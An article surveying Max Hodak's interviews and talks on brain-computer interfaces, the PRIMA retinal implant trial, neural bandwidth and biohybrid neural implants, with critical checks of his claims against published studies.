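# Max Hodak's interviews and talks on brain implants, consciousness and AI

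## Who Max Hodak is and where Hodak has spoken

Max Hodak is an American biomedical engineer and entrepreneur who works on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that pass signals directly between the nervous system and a machine. In 2016 Hodak co-founded Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, and ran it day to day as president until early 2021. Hodak now leads Science Corporation, which makes PRIMA, a chip implanted under the retina that restores some central vision. The company is also developing implants that carry living neurons. In interviews and talks, most from 2025 and 2026, Hodak argues that such devices will be used first as treatments and will eventually expand what a mind can be.

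Hodak started programming at six, according to Connie Loizos's TechCrunch article *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something stranger* (December 2025). In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2026), Hodak tells a family story about crying on the floor of a Barnes & Noble until his parents bought a book on Visual Basic. His interest in brains came later, when he saw *The Matrix* in fifth grade. He recalls in Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness* thinking that if a machine could simulate the world, the brain was the only thing that really mattered.

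Hodak took a degree in biomedical engineering at Duke University in 2012. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who has since become a public critic of commercial BCI ventures, ran a laboratory there that taught monkeys to control machines by brain activity alone. The laboratory did not usually take undergraduates, but Hodak got in through an independent study in the chemistry department and worked under a graduate student named Tim Hanson. Hodak dates this primate research back to 2008. MyFit, a college admissions start-up, came out of the same years. The idea for Transcriptic also came from that time, when Hodak had to press a button on a measuring instrument every three hours for three days in another campus laboratory. Transcriptic let scientists run experiments over the internet in a single robotic laboratory. It reached millions of dollars in revenue, but Hodak, who stepped down as chief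 executive in 2017, now says that its early promise "was not fulfilled".

Hodak's involvement with Neuralink began in early 2016 with an email from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Under the subject line "crazy question", Altman wrote that Musk was starting a brain-computer interface company and asked who should run it. Hodak first thought of some friends at MIT, then wrote back an hour later and asked to be considered. In Arena Magazine's slightly different account, Altman recommended Hodak to Musk outright. Musk already had a name for the company and a motive, the worry that AI would leave humanity behind, but no particular device in mind. Through the second half of 2016, a shifting group met about once a week in the evening. Several knew each other from Duke, including Hanson, who had come up with a "sewing machine" for stitching fine threads of electrodes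 into the brain.

The fullest outside account of what followed is Kahn and Vanian's (2022) Fortune article, *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup*, which drew on a half-dozen former employees, most of them anonymous. Musk kept control of major decisions but visited about once a week at first and later only about twice a quarter. Hodak ran operations and often told staff to change priorities after those visits, sometimes jarringly. Former employees also recalled that Hodak put software managers in charge of building new offices "to shake things up", and that the project then ran into months of delays. Musk and Hodak's relationship worsened as the company fell behind Musk's timelines.

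On 1 May 2021 Hodak announced on Twitter that the job at Neuralink had ended some weeks earlier. When someone objected to leaders quitting before a company has a product on the market, Hodak replied "Same." Kahn and Vanian read that as a sign that Hodak had not chosen to leave; Hodak declined to comment. Gizmodo's *Neuralink Co-Founder Unveils Rival Company That Won't Require Patients to Drill Holes* did not settle the question. Duke Capital Partners' *Founder Spotlight* presents the exit as Hodak's decision, made because the tools for something new were finally within reach. In later interviews Hodak speaks warmly of the Neuralink years, calls them the "ultimate startup PhD", and regrets not going to work for somebody like Musk sooner.

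Within months, Hodak started Science Corporation with three former Neuralink colleagues and a large cheque from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to StrictlyVC's *Netflix makes an $82.7B play for Warner Bros*. The company first showed its own retinal device, the Science Eye, which it had tried in rabbits. It later acquired PRIMA, a Stanford invention, by buying the assets of Pixium Vision, the financially troubled Paris company that had been developing it. By November 2026 PRIMA had approval in Germany, and investors had put another $400 million into Science at a valuation of $3.5 billion, as Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reported.

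### Neurons, electrodes and brain-computer interfaces

A neuron, or nerve cell, gathers signals from other neurons. When those signals add up to enough, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The fibre ends at a synapse, a junction where the pulse releases chemicals that excite or quiet the next cell. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The cortex, its folded outer layer, carries out much of the processing for seeing, planning movements and using language. An electrode is a small electrical contact that can pick up the voltage of a nearby neuron's spike or deliver current to make neurons fire.

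Hodak usually starts from the idea that the brain is a computer shut inside the skull. Everything it learns about the world, and every command it gives, travels through 12 pairs of cranial nerves, such as the optic nerves, and 31 pairs of spinal nerves. Hodak likens these nerves to a software interface. A device that controlled all the signals they carry would control what the person takes to be real.

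Brain activity is easiest to interpret near the brain's inputs and outputs. Primary motor cortex, the strip near the top of the head that many BCI companies record from, is often only two synapses away from a muscle. One neuron there may fire when a finger opens and another when it closes, so a program can learn to turn the recorded pattern into cursor movement, which is called motor decoding. Farther from the inputs and outputs, the patterns represent more abstract things, such as faces or kinds of object, and are harder to match to anything outside the brain.

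The brain also adapts to the program. Hodak says that in the earliest experiments, researchers did no fitting. They picked a handful of neurons and set a rule in advance, such that more firing in one neuron moved the cursor up and more firing in another moved it down, and the brain had to learn to use it. Hodak also says that if a light flashes whenever a single neuron fires, almost anywhere in cortex, a person watching the light can learn to control that neuron within a couple of minutes.

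The hardware of brain implants has changed more than the principle. The Utah Array, which dates from 1992, is a square of silicon with 100 needles, each of which can in theory record one neuron. Kahn and Vanian describe Neuralink's implant as having 64 flexible threads with 16 electrodes on each, or 1,024 in all. Hodak thinks Neuralink's real advance was making electronics small and cool enough for surgeons to close the skin over them. Earlier devices needed a connector through the scalp, which could let in infections. Hodak credits phone makers, who paid to develop the components.

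Hodak uses "BCI" more broadly than many people, who often take it to mean a device in the cortex that reads intentions. Hodak also counts cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the nerve of the inner ear, and retinal chips like PRIMA, and compares the whole category to pharmaceuticals, which include many products for many purposes. The definition is reasonable, since the retina is nerve tissue, but it means that success with a chip in the eye counts as success for "BCI", even though the chip involves no brain surgery and doesn't address most of the problems of working in the cortex.

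### The interviews and talks

Very few records exist of Hodak speaking publicly during the Neuralink years. The company worked mostly in secret for its first four years, apart from one public recruiting event in July 2019, which Musk opened before handing over to Hodak. According to the news site Heavy, Hodak said there that Neuralink built on a long line of academic research, and that the Utah Array was unsuitable because it provokes an immune response that can damage the device over the years. No long interview with Hodak from 2017 to 2021 has been found. Even in 2025, the podcast Core Memory, run by the journalist Ashlee Vance, said that Hodak "has done relatively few interviews over the years".

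Science's unveiling in 2022 drew brief press coverage. Hodak told Bloomberg that the company would start with very disabled patients and that, five or six generations on, a tiny implant in the eye could replace glasses and virtual reality goggles. Futurism covered the same idea in *Neuralink Cofounder Says New Company's Eye Implant Could Be Ultimate VR Tech*. Hodak's long conversations began only in February 2025, with the neuroscientist David Eagleman on the podcast *Inner Cosmos*. That spring Hodak spoke at the Abundance Summit. Moonshots Podcast later released the talk as episode 171 (2025), and Live Forever Club condensed it in *Ex Neuralink founder: AI enhanced bodies are nearly here*.

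Only circumstantial evidence identifies the event and interviewer for the talk "Can The Brain Merge With Artificial Intelligence?" The transcript, *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), calls the interviewer only "Alex" and doesn't name the event. Hodak mentions on stage that the New England Journal of Medicine had published the PRIMA trial about a month before. The trial was published in October 2025, which suggests the talk took place in mid-November. Lusa's *Portugal: People's brains 'hacked' by social media* (2025) reports that Hodak spoke at Web Summit in Lisbon that week, so the talk was probably given there. Alex is probably Alex Kantrowitz, since the title follows the pattern of Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*.

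Two of Hodak's podcast interviews from 2026 have only approximate dates. Protocol Labs' *Announcing the Juan Benet Podcast* introduces Hodak as the first guest, and the feed of Benet's *Juan Benet Podcast* (2026) dates the third episode to 27 May, so Hodak's episode came out before then. Vance's second conversation with Hodak, Core Memory's first live recording, was online by June 2026. It must have taken place after Hodak's interview with Arena, because it covers Science's work on keeping organs alive outside the body, which the company announced the day after that interview. Tech Europe's *Max Hodak* lists another stage interview on 1 June, and Scientific American's *Max Hodak* followed two weeks later.

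| Date | Host or event | Length, where known | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Neuralink launch presentation | | Why Neuralink rejected the Utah Array; control through an iPhone app |
| 2022 | Bloomberg and Futurism | print | The Science Eye; patients first, displays later |
| February 2025 | *Inner Cosmos*, David Eagleman | | Using cells to listen to other cells; communication between brains |
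| Spring 2025 | Core Memory, "Max Hodak Loves Brains" | | Hodak's background and views on business |
| 15 May 2025 | Moonshots Podcast, from the Abundance Summit | | Chips with living neurons; present BCIs at about 7 bits per second, speech at 40 |
| November 2025 (probable) | "Can The Brain Merge With Artificial Intelligence?" | | A "third hemisphere"; who will pay for implants |
| 14 November 2025 | Lusa | print | The iPhone as a bigger worry than brain implants |
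| By 5 December 2025 | On stage with Connie Loizos | | Lessons from Neuralink |
| Early 2026 (probable) | Arena Magazine | print | Consciousness as an engineering problem; added patches of cortex |
| 9 March 2026 | Y Combinator, Garry Tan | 53 minutes | The "crazy question" email; step-by-step account of how BCIs work |
| Before 27 May 2026 | Juan Benet | | Growing new functional areas of the brain |
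| 1 June 2026 | Tech Europe conference | 20 minutes | Billed as a talk on the frontiers of science and technology |
| By June 2026 | Core Memory, live in San Francisco | over 65 minutes | Organ preservation; audience questions; surprises by 2035 |
| 16 June 2026 | Scientific American, Rachel Nuwer | print | AI as a new industrial revolution; slow regulation |
| Autumn 2026 | TechCrunch Disrupt | | PRIMA in trials for Stargardt's disease, an inherited cause of blindness |

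### How far to trust the record

Several of the hosts own part of Hodak's company, Science. Y Combinator took part in the $230 million round described in Cooley's *Science Corporation Closes $230 Million Series C* (2026). Science announced the round four days before the interview with Tan appeared. Tan had known Hodak since Hodak was in Y Combinator's programme. Protocol Labs discloses that Science is in the portfolio of its neurotechnology arm, and Duke Capital Partners lists Hodak as a portfolio founder. Other hosts are simply admirers. Arena's profile quotes an investor who calls Hodak "the smartest person I know" and ends with encouragement for Hodak.

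The effect is that interviewers ask few follow-up questions. Hodak told Tan that the first people to live to a thousand may well be alive already, and Tan moved on to the interface between computers and humans. When Hodak said on stage that science might explain within a decade how separate neurons produce one experience, "Alex" answered "Wow." The same interviewer did ask whether implants would create a superior class of humans and who would pay for them, but the second question came with about a minute left. Hodak often supplies caveats unprompted. He has said that a Stanford professor invented PRIMA, that nobody has yet put the living-neuron implant in a person, and that today's cortical implants would be no use to someone who can type.

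The passages on the state of the field and on advice to young scientists in Duke Capital Partners' profile match Hodak's answers in Scientific American almost phrase for phrase, so on these topics the two sources count as one statement and don't corroborate each other.

Software made most of the transcripts, and some errors change the meaning. In the Y Combinator transcript, Hodak announces a trial in "uninherited retinal disease", where the context makes clear that Hodak said "an inherited", which means the opposite. An AI model edited the transcript of the talk with "Alex", and partway through, Hodak's spoken answers turn into bulleted lists, so its exact wording deserves little weight. Summaries can also be inaccurate. Tan said that more than 40 people had received the retinal implant, but Stellar Moments' *Max Hodak* (2026) reported this as restored sight in over 40 patients, while Arena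 gives 27.

The Y Combinator interview goes deepest on how the devices work, because Tan keeps asking for plain explanations and Hodak gives them. Arena is the most detailed on consciousness. Eagleman, who questions Hodak on *Inner Cosmos*, is the only neuroscientist among the hosts. The live Core Memory recording is the longest of those with a known running time and comes closest to scepticism. It includes a segment on implants that "work" without helping the patient and an audience question about whether the AI boom in biotechnology is real.

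## From restoring sight to enhancing healthy people

Hodak's argument for brain-computer interfaces starts from his view that humanity "just isn't very good at drug discovery", as he told Y Combinator. Researchers occasionally get lucky, as with the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, but more often a company spends a decade on a molecule, runs a trial and learns that it doesn't work. A drug also has to correct whatever went wrong inside a cell, which differs from disease to disease. Hodak thinks an engineer working on the nervous system can ignore most of that and just get the signal to the next working cell.

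His examples are devices whose effects anyone can see. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes implanted far inside the brain deliver pulses of current, and a person with Parkinson's who couldn't hold a pencil stops shaking. People with Neuralink's implant can play video games within about an hour of first using it. In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, Hodak contrasts these devices with a gene therapy for blindness that costs almost a million dollars, suits about 3% of patients and, in his view, barely slows the loss of sight.

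Hodak didn't name the therapy, but the description fits Luxturna, which US regulators approved in 2017 for people with faults in the RPE65 gene. If he meant Luxturna, he understated its benefits. Stephen Russell and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2017 that treated patients got better at walking an obstacle course in dim light, while untreated patients barely changed.

Hodak also compares neural engineering's successes with the other approach's failures, though neural engineering has had failures too. Pixium, PRIMA's previous owner, sold a different retinal implant, Iris. Hodak told Eagleman (2025), in *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?*, that Pixium withdrew Iris because its casing didn't last long enough in patients. He gives no count of successes and failures for either approach, so his general claim rests on a handful of cases. The claim is better supported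 for the disease that PRIMA treats. According to Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, the approved drugs only slow that disease and require an injection into the eye every month or two, and no drug or cell therapy has meaningfully improved patients' sight.

### How PRIMA works

Age-related macular degeneration kills rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells, in the centre of the retina. People with its late "dry" form, geographic atrophy, have a blind patch in the middle of their view and keep low-resolution vision around it. Frank Holz, the trial's lead author, told Scientific American that these patients can't read, recognise faces, drive or watch television. Most of the retina's other cells survive, as does the optic nerve.

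PRIMA sends images through those surviving cells. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket computer processes the image, enlarging it if the wearer wants. A projector in the glasses then sends the image into the eye as pulses of near-infrared light, 30 times a second. The light falls on a chip 2 mm square and 0.03 mm thick, which a surgeon has implanted under the retina where the rods and cones used to be. Each of the chip's 378 pixels is a tiny solar cell with an electrode in the middle, and it produces a pulse of current when light hits it. The current excites the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the rods and cones. The bipolar cells pass the signal to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve.

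The chip needs no battery or cable, because the light supplies both the picture and the power. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* explains that the pixels only work in light much brighter than ordinary room light. The light is infrared, which doesn't dazzle the wearer because their remaining rods and cones can't detect it.

Patients need training before the implant is useful. Hodak says that a brain that gets no input from the eye amplifies its own noise, and that many blind people see things that aren't there. If staff flash the laser and play a tone together a few times, patients still report a flash when they hear the tone alone. They spend the first few hours learning to tell real flashes from phantom ones. Eventually they see in black and white, over a small part of the visual field.

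Hodak thinks PRIMA works because it stimulates the retina's bipolar cells, so the retina still compresses the image itself. By his figures, 150 million rods and cones feed 100 million bipolar cells, which feed only 1.5 million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In the rods and cones, the image is a bitmap of light and dark. By the time it reaches the ganglion cells, the retina has compressed it about a hundredfold into edges, movement and colour. Projecting a bitmap onto the ganglion cells is therefore like writing raw pixels into a compressed file. Nobody knows the code these cells use, and Hodak estimates that working it out would mean tuning about a million settings for every patient.

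The best-known earlier device, Second Sight's Argus II, stimulated the ganglion cells. Hodak says its users saw separate flashes and worked out letters from their positions, whereas PRIMA's users see shapes. *An update on visual prosthesis* supports the general idea, listing the use of the retina's surviving circuits as the advantage of implants placed under the retina. But Holz and colleagues attribute Argus II's coarse vision both to its widely spaced electrodes and to its current, which also activated fibres from distant ganglion cells and distorted the picture. PRIMA changed both the layer stimulated and the electrode spacing, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

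### What the trial found

Holz and colleagues gave the implant to 38 people at 17 hospitals in five European countries. The patients were 79 on average, had geographic atrophy in both eyes, and saw 20/320 or worse in the eye to be treated. (Someone with 20/320 vision must be 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 320 feet.) The trial had no control group, and the researchers compared each patient's eye-chart scores before and after surgery. Science paid for much of the work and analysed the data, which an independent safety board reviewed.

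After a year, 32 patients came back for testing. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Twenty-six of the 32 could read at least ten more letters on the chart, the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful gain. The largest gain was 59 letters.

| | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for vision, of 38 | 32 | 18 |
| Average gain with the glasses | 24.5 letters | 29 letters |
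| Gained 15 letters or more | 25 of 32 | 14 of 18 |
| Serious adverse events | 26, in 19 people | 3 more after month 12 |

The three-year figures come from a press release from Science Corp. (2026), which quotes Hodak as saying that PRIMA works better at month 36 than at month six. He may be right, but by month 36 the researchers could assess the vision of fewer than half of the original 38 patients, and people who do well with a device have more reason to keep attending follow-up visits. If none of the missing patients had improved, 14 of 38 (37%) would have gained 15 letters, compared with the 78% that the company reports.

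Half of the patients had a serious adverse event in the first year. The most common was raised pressure in the eye. Three people developed a hole in the macula, the central part of the retina, and one had a detached retina. Doctors traced all the events to the surgery, or to both the surgery and the chip, and most cleared up within two months. The patch of dead retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes and 2.5 in the untreated ones, a difference the researchers attributed to the operation. The patients' natural sight did not measurably worsen.

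The glasses' zoom accounts for much of the result. Holz and colleagues also tested patients without the camera or magnification. Their average acuity was 20/417, which is almost exactly what the pixel size allows and no better than the 20/320 limit for entering the trial. During the eye-chart test, patients could enlarge the image up to 12 times, which helped some read letters as small as 20/42. An ordinary electronic magnifier also enlarges text, but the trial didn't compare PRIMA with one. The researchers point out that a telescope implanted in the eye typically adds about 12 letters, half of PRIMA's average, and that PRIMA enlarges only the centre of the view and leaves side vision unchanged. That is a fair argument, but the telescope figure comes from a different study.

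At home, 27 of the 32 patients could read letters, numbers and words with the device, but their answers to a standard questionnaire on how poor sight affects daily life did not improve. The researchers say the trial was too small to detect a change and that the questionnaire may not suit people who see so little. Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential* identifies Frank Brodie as Science's medical director for PRIMA. In BrightFocus' *PRIMA implant brings vision restoration within reach*, he says that patients read again but "not fast, not quickly". Hodak usually describes someone who hasn't seen a face in ten years reading every letter on an eye chart, which is closer to the best case than to the average.

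### Were they the first blind people to read again?

Hodak told Eagleman in February 2025 that PRIMA's patients were the first blind people in history, "as far as we know", to read again. He repeated the claim that spring in the talk released by Moonshots (2025), but it is wrong. In *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters and combine them to words* (2011), Eberhart Zrenner and colleagues described placing a chip with 1,500 light-sensitive elements under the retinas of three people blind from hereditary disease. One of them could read whole words in large letters and name objects such as a knife and fork. Holz and colleagues mention a later version of that implant, Alpha IMS, as an attempt at artificial vision that preceded PRIMA, but give no results for it.

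PRIMA had helped people read before Science existed. In its first trial, three of five patients learned to recognise sequences of letters reliably. Daniel Palanker, PRIMA's inventor, and his colleagues published that result in 2020.

By March 2026, Hodak was claiming instead that PRIMA's trial was the first to create form vision, a coherent image rather than scattered flashes. Zrenner's patient casts doubt on that claim too. The 2011 result still supports Hodak's theory of why PRIMA works, since Zrenner's chip also sat under the retina, where it could stimulate cells before the retina compresses the visual signal. PRIMA's real advance is that it lets many more people read, with a simpler, cable-free implant.

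### Approval and money

In July 2026 PRIMA received a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The mark covers 30 countries, and Science Corp. said it was applying for reimbursement country by country. In the spring of 2025 Hodak had expected European sales, and hoped for American ones, by early 2026. The CE mark came a few months later than that, and PRIMA is not yet on sale in the US.

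Science is seeking American approval under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, which covers conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people in the US a year. The exemption requires evidence of probable benefit rather than full proof that a device works. Citing TechCrunch, Dina (2026) says in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* that Science convinced the regulator that advanced macular degeneration in both eyes is rare enough to qualify. The company's trial in people with Stargardt's disease is relevant to the argument about drugs, because Hodak says the reason the rods and cones died doesn't matter for an implant.

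Revenue from PRIMA is also supposed to fund everything else Hodak wants to build. At the Abundance Summit, he said he expected about $200,000 per patient in the US, mostly from Medicare, the public insurer for older people, and $150,000 in Europe. Two or three thousand patients a year would bring in around half a billion dollars. Without a profitable company, he said, the field will always risk a "winter" in which investors lose interest.

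Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) put Science's value at $1.5 billion in March, second only to Neuralink among brain implant companies, and the November round more than doubled that. Both valuations come from unnamed people familiar with the deals. Stan's *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (2026) reports that Science has raised more than $900 million since 2021. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts only $703 million, partly because it leaves out $104 million of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) that may overlap with other rounds.

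### From patients to everyone else

Hodak expects implants to reach the wider population through patients. Brain surgery is dangerous, so companies start with the most disabled people, for whom even a basic device is worth the risk. As devices improve, they become worth the risk for people who have lost less, including those losing abilities as they age. "Everybody eventually becomes a patient", Hodak told Eagleman, and past some age an implant that restores a failing ability makes sense. In the last step, a device gives back more than the patient lost. Hodak told Y Combinator that a person who has suffered something terrible then has "a capability that you're jealous of".

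Hodak doesn't think healthy people will sign up for implants soon. In February 2025 he ruled out healthy 40-year-olds having holes drilled in their skulls "anytime soon", and he said much the same of 30-year-olds that November and the following March. His pitch was less cautious in 2022, when Futurism reported on the idea of an eye implant as the "ultimate AR/VR display technology". Patients came first then too, but he now talks much less about displays. Still, in November 2025 he thought that within four or five years some patients, perhaps after a stroke, might come to see their injury as an opportunity.

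The point about ageing is sound. *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients* reports that macular degeneration affects 1.5% of Americans over 40 and more than 15% of those over 80. Only some patients, however, reach the stage that PRIMA treats.

There is much less support for the last step, enhancing healthy people. Hodak sees a path to near-normal acuity and colour within ten years. That would bring a blind person roughly level with a sighted one, but it would give a sighted person no reason to want the chip, which replaces rods and cones. The trial only accepted people whose patch of dead retina was larger than the implant. In a healthy eye, the chip would displace cells that provide far better vision than it does.

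Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's paralysed first patient, has the closest thing so far to an ability that healthy people might envy. He told the interviewer "Alex" that he could move a cursor faster than ordinary players because he only had to think of the movement. Hodak agreed that the implant saves tens of milliseconds by skipping the path from brain to muscle. That is a real advantage in a video game, but far from enough to justify elective brain surgery.

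Healthy people may not need to wait for any of this. Hodak doesn't work on ultrasound, but he told Y Combinator that it might one day stimulate the brain to bring on sleep or focus, like a "digital Ambien" or "digital Adderall". The best versions still require a hole in the skull, but he expects engineers to solve that problem. Others are already investing in the idea. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, licensed an ultrasound chip programme in September 2026 (InsideBCI, 2026). A month later, Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, described a start-up that had raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery. If such products work, the first enhanced people could be ordinary customers, and only abilities that need an implant would have to reach sick and old people first.

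### Keeping the brain alive

Hodak's aims go beyond restoring sight. The brain is the only organ he cares about, because a person can get a new heart or liver but not a new brain. He regards the heart and pancreas as support equipment and would be "pretty disappointed" if one of them killed him. He thinks that if doctors could keep the brain healthy and connected to the world, the rest of the body would become "swappable parts", and medicine might not need to cure heart disease or cancer.

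Science's smallest project, Vessel, is part of this plan. It works on perfusion, the pumping of oxygenated blood through an organ or a body by machine. Hodak traces the idea to an article in The Lancet about a 17-year-old in Boston who was waiting for new lungs. A machine did the work of his lungs while he played video games, did homework and saw friends in an intensive care suite that cost half a million dollars a month. Then a complication made him ineligible for a transplant. By Hodak's account, the staff stopped replacing the machine's oxygenator, and a week later it clotted and he died.

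The doctors had asked whether it was fair to support this patient for longer when they couldn't do it for everybody. Hodak saw that as an engineering problem. He wants a machine the boy could have worn home as a backpack, and one for donated organs small enough to check as airline luggage. He says current systems for organs cost about $500,000 and travel by private jet. A portable machine would also need tubes that skin can heal around, to keep infection out.

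Machines that preserve a donated liver for a day are already in use, so the transplant half of the project builds on working technology. Supporting a person for years is much harder, and Hodak admits that hospitals can already keep a dying body alive almost indefinitely, in a state that patients ask to end. He thinks vision, hearing, balance and movement through implants would make such a life worth living. But the brain also ages, and Hodak's plan does not include a way to replace it, so replacing every other organ would do nothing for dementia.

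### Who would pay

Successful treatments would make the fairness question harder. Hodak told "Alex" that healthcare is close to a fixed pot of money, and that each treatment that works is one more thing to spend it on. He said everyone was pleased when phones and computers fell in price by almost 90% over twenty years and people spent ten times as much on them, but that it would be a catastrophe if new technology let people spend ten times as much on healthcare. He expects "some kind of reckoning", but offered no solution. In Scientific American he was more hopeful, arguing that technology makes amazing things affordable "if we don't get in our own way".

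PRIMA's price shows the difficulty. At the Abundance Summit, Hodak estimated that there are about 250,000 possible patients in total (the transcript has a stray dollar sign). At $200,000 each, treating them all would cost $50 billion. Patients also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped supporting its implants when it ran short of money, leaving people with ageing electronics in their eyes and nobody to repair them.

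Public insurers pay for treatment but have little reason to pay to enhance healthy people. So if Hodak's last step happens, the first healthy buyers will probably be people who can afford the surgery themselves. When "Alex" asked whether implants would create a class of humans with powers over the rest, Hodak said it was "certainly possible" and then talked about how serious the operations are. At the Abundance Summit he went a little further, saying that people who connect themselves to such technology will have a huge advantage and that societies need to think about that.

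## How much a brain connection can carry, and whether it could join minds

Hodak judges BCIs for communication by their bandwidth in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square from a grid of 1,024 conveys ten bits. In the talk released by Moonshots Podcast, Hodak gave rates of half a bit per second for implants in blood vessels, 5 to 7 for electrodes in the cortex, about 10 for human attention and about 40 for spoken language. He had already told Eagleman that a speech decoder at UC Davis, which turns the brain activity behind attempted speech into words, reached 20 to 25. By March 2026, his figure for motor decoding had risen to 10.

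Hodak's figure for implants in blood vessels is plausible. Thomas Oxley and colleagues reported in 2021 that two paralysed people with Synchron's implant, which sits in a vein beside motor cortex, typed 14 and 20 characters a minute. But the implant supplied only the clicks while an eye tracker moved the cursor, so their eye movements carried much of the information. Hodak's numbers for motor decoding fit the range of reported results. Chethan Pandarinath and colleagues measured up to about 4 bits per second with Utah Arrays in 2017. Neuralink announced in 2024 that Noland Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, and that its own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

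Hodak's figure of 40 bits per second for speech decoding looks too high. It evidently comes from a 2019 study in which Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech in all of them carries close to 39 bits per second, because faster languages carry less information per syllable. English conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Nicholas Card and colleagues at UC Davis reported in 2024 that a man with ALS conversed through their decoder at about 32 words a minute, a fifth of that speed, or about 8 bits per second. Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco had reached 78 words a minute in 2023, or about 19 bits per second, but with a quarter of the words wrong.

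Hodak's figure of 10 bits per second for attention matches an estimate that Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister published in Neuron in 2025. They counted only what a listener couldn't have predicted from context, and by that measure speech carries about 13 bits per second. Hodak puts speech at 40, and quoting that beside the 10 for attention makes it sound as if people talk four times faster than they can listen.

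Hodak's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If thinking is the bottleneck, a faster brain connection won't let people converse much faster, and Zheng and Meister say much the same about Neuralink. Hodak sees two other uses for bandwidth. The first is sending pictures and sounds, which people take in easily but can't send out. Someone who imagines a scene now has to describe it in words, but an implant might transmit the scene itself. The second is adding new areas of cortex. A person would still speak at 40 bits per second but might have more skill, knowledge or memory to draw on. He described these areas to Arena Magazine as patches of cortex "pre-trained to have some reasoning capability".

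Nobody has built such a patch, but researchers have at least begun to get images out of the brain. In 2019, Guohua Shen and colleagues used MRI scans to reconstruct rough versions of simple shapes that people were imagining. The recipient of a transmitted image would still have to look at it with ordinary attention, so the gain would be in detail that words can't convey.

### Why Hodak gave up on wires

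The brain has no empty space, so even a very thin electrode kills cells on its way in. At the Abundance Summit, Hodak gave the example of an implant that destroys 50,000 cells to record from 500 neurons, or 100 cells for each neuron. He thinks that may be acceptable for someone with a serious spinal injury. But if damage grew in proportion, recording from a million neurons would destroy 100 million cells.

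Neuroscientists call this ratio the butcher number. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for dozens of devices from the volume of tissue each one displaces or damages. The estimates for needle arrays implanted in patients were about 190 to 290, worse than Hodak's example. At the cell density used in those estimates, 100 million neurons would fill about four cubic centimetres of cortex.

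Newer designs destroy far fewer cells for each neuron they record. The ratio was about 8 to 1 for a system of flexible threads with 3,072 electrodes, as many as in the system Neuralink described in rats in 2019, and about 2 to 1 or slightly less for the best animal probes. At the latter rate, recording from a million neurons would destroy two million cells. Hodak's figure of 100 therefore fairly describes older hardware, and he has also used a lower one. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces*, an essay he and his team published in November 2024, gives the example of 10,000 cells destroyed to record from 1,000.

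Still, no device in the review achieved a ratio below 1, and recording nearly every neuron in a region would need one under 0.05. The obstacle is that thinner probes bend too easily. A probe's stiffness falls with the fourth power of its diameter, so a probe half as thick is sixteen times easier to bend, and below about 5 micrometres it buckles before it gets into the brain. Surgeons can push a floppier thread in with a stiff needle, but the needle does the damage. Hodak is right that wires can't reach most of the neurons in a region, though they can probably reach considerably more than his arithmetic suggests.

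Wires are even worse at sending signals into the brain. If a stimulating electrode is too small, Hodak told Eagleman, its current splits water in the brain into hydrogen and oxygen. A larger one activates many neurons at once. In visual cortex, one of them might represent red, its neighbour an edge and the next a direction of movement. Stimulating them together averages out this information, so the person sees only a flash in a particular place.

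### An implant that grows into the brain

Hodak proposes a biohybrid neural interface, in which living neurons make the connections. His company, Science, edits stem cells so that the immune system won't attack the neurons they become. Some edits suppress proteins that would mark the cells as foreign, and others add proteins that inhibit immune cells. Hodak doesn't consider this solved, but the alternative, making neurons from each patient's own cells, would take many months and cost over a million dollars a patient. Because the immune system could no longer clear away a graft that went wrong, he also wants a built-in kill switch that would destroy the added cells if the patient swallowed a particular vitamin.

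Another edit gives the neurons a protein that makes them fire when light hits them. In the device, the cells sit in a gel between tiny LEDs and electrodes. An LED sends a signal into the brain by making a neuron fire, and an electrode detects when the brain makes the neuron fire. Using light for one direction and electricity for the other keeps the signals from interfering. The chips Hodak described in February 2025 had 4,000 LEDs and 4,000 electrodes, and he planned to stack them to reach hundreds of thousands.

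A surgeon lays the device on the surface of the brain, cells facing down. The cell bodies stay in the device, while their fibres grow into the cortex and form synapses there. Hodak says that in mice the fibres first connect almost everywhere, and after four to six weeks they start to retract from some places, depending on the activity passing through them. He estimates that each cell forms about 1,000 synapses, so a million cells would form a billion.

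That last number is a poor measure of bandwidth, because a neuron sends the same spike to all its synapses. A million neurons can send at most a million separate signals, however many connections they make, and a device with 100,000 electrodes couldn't read even those signals individually.

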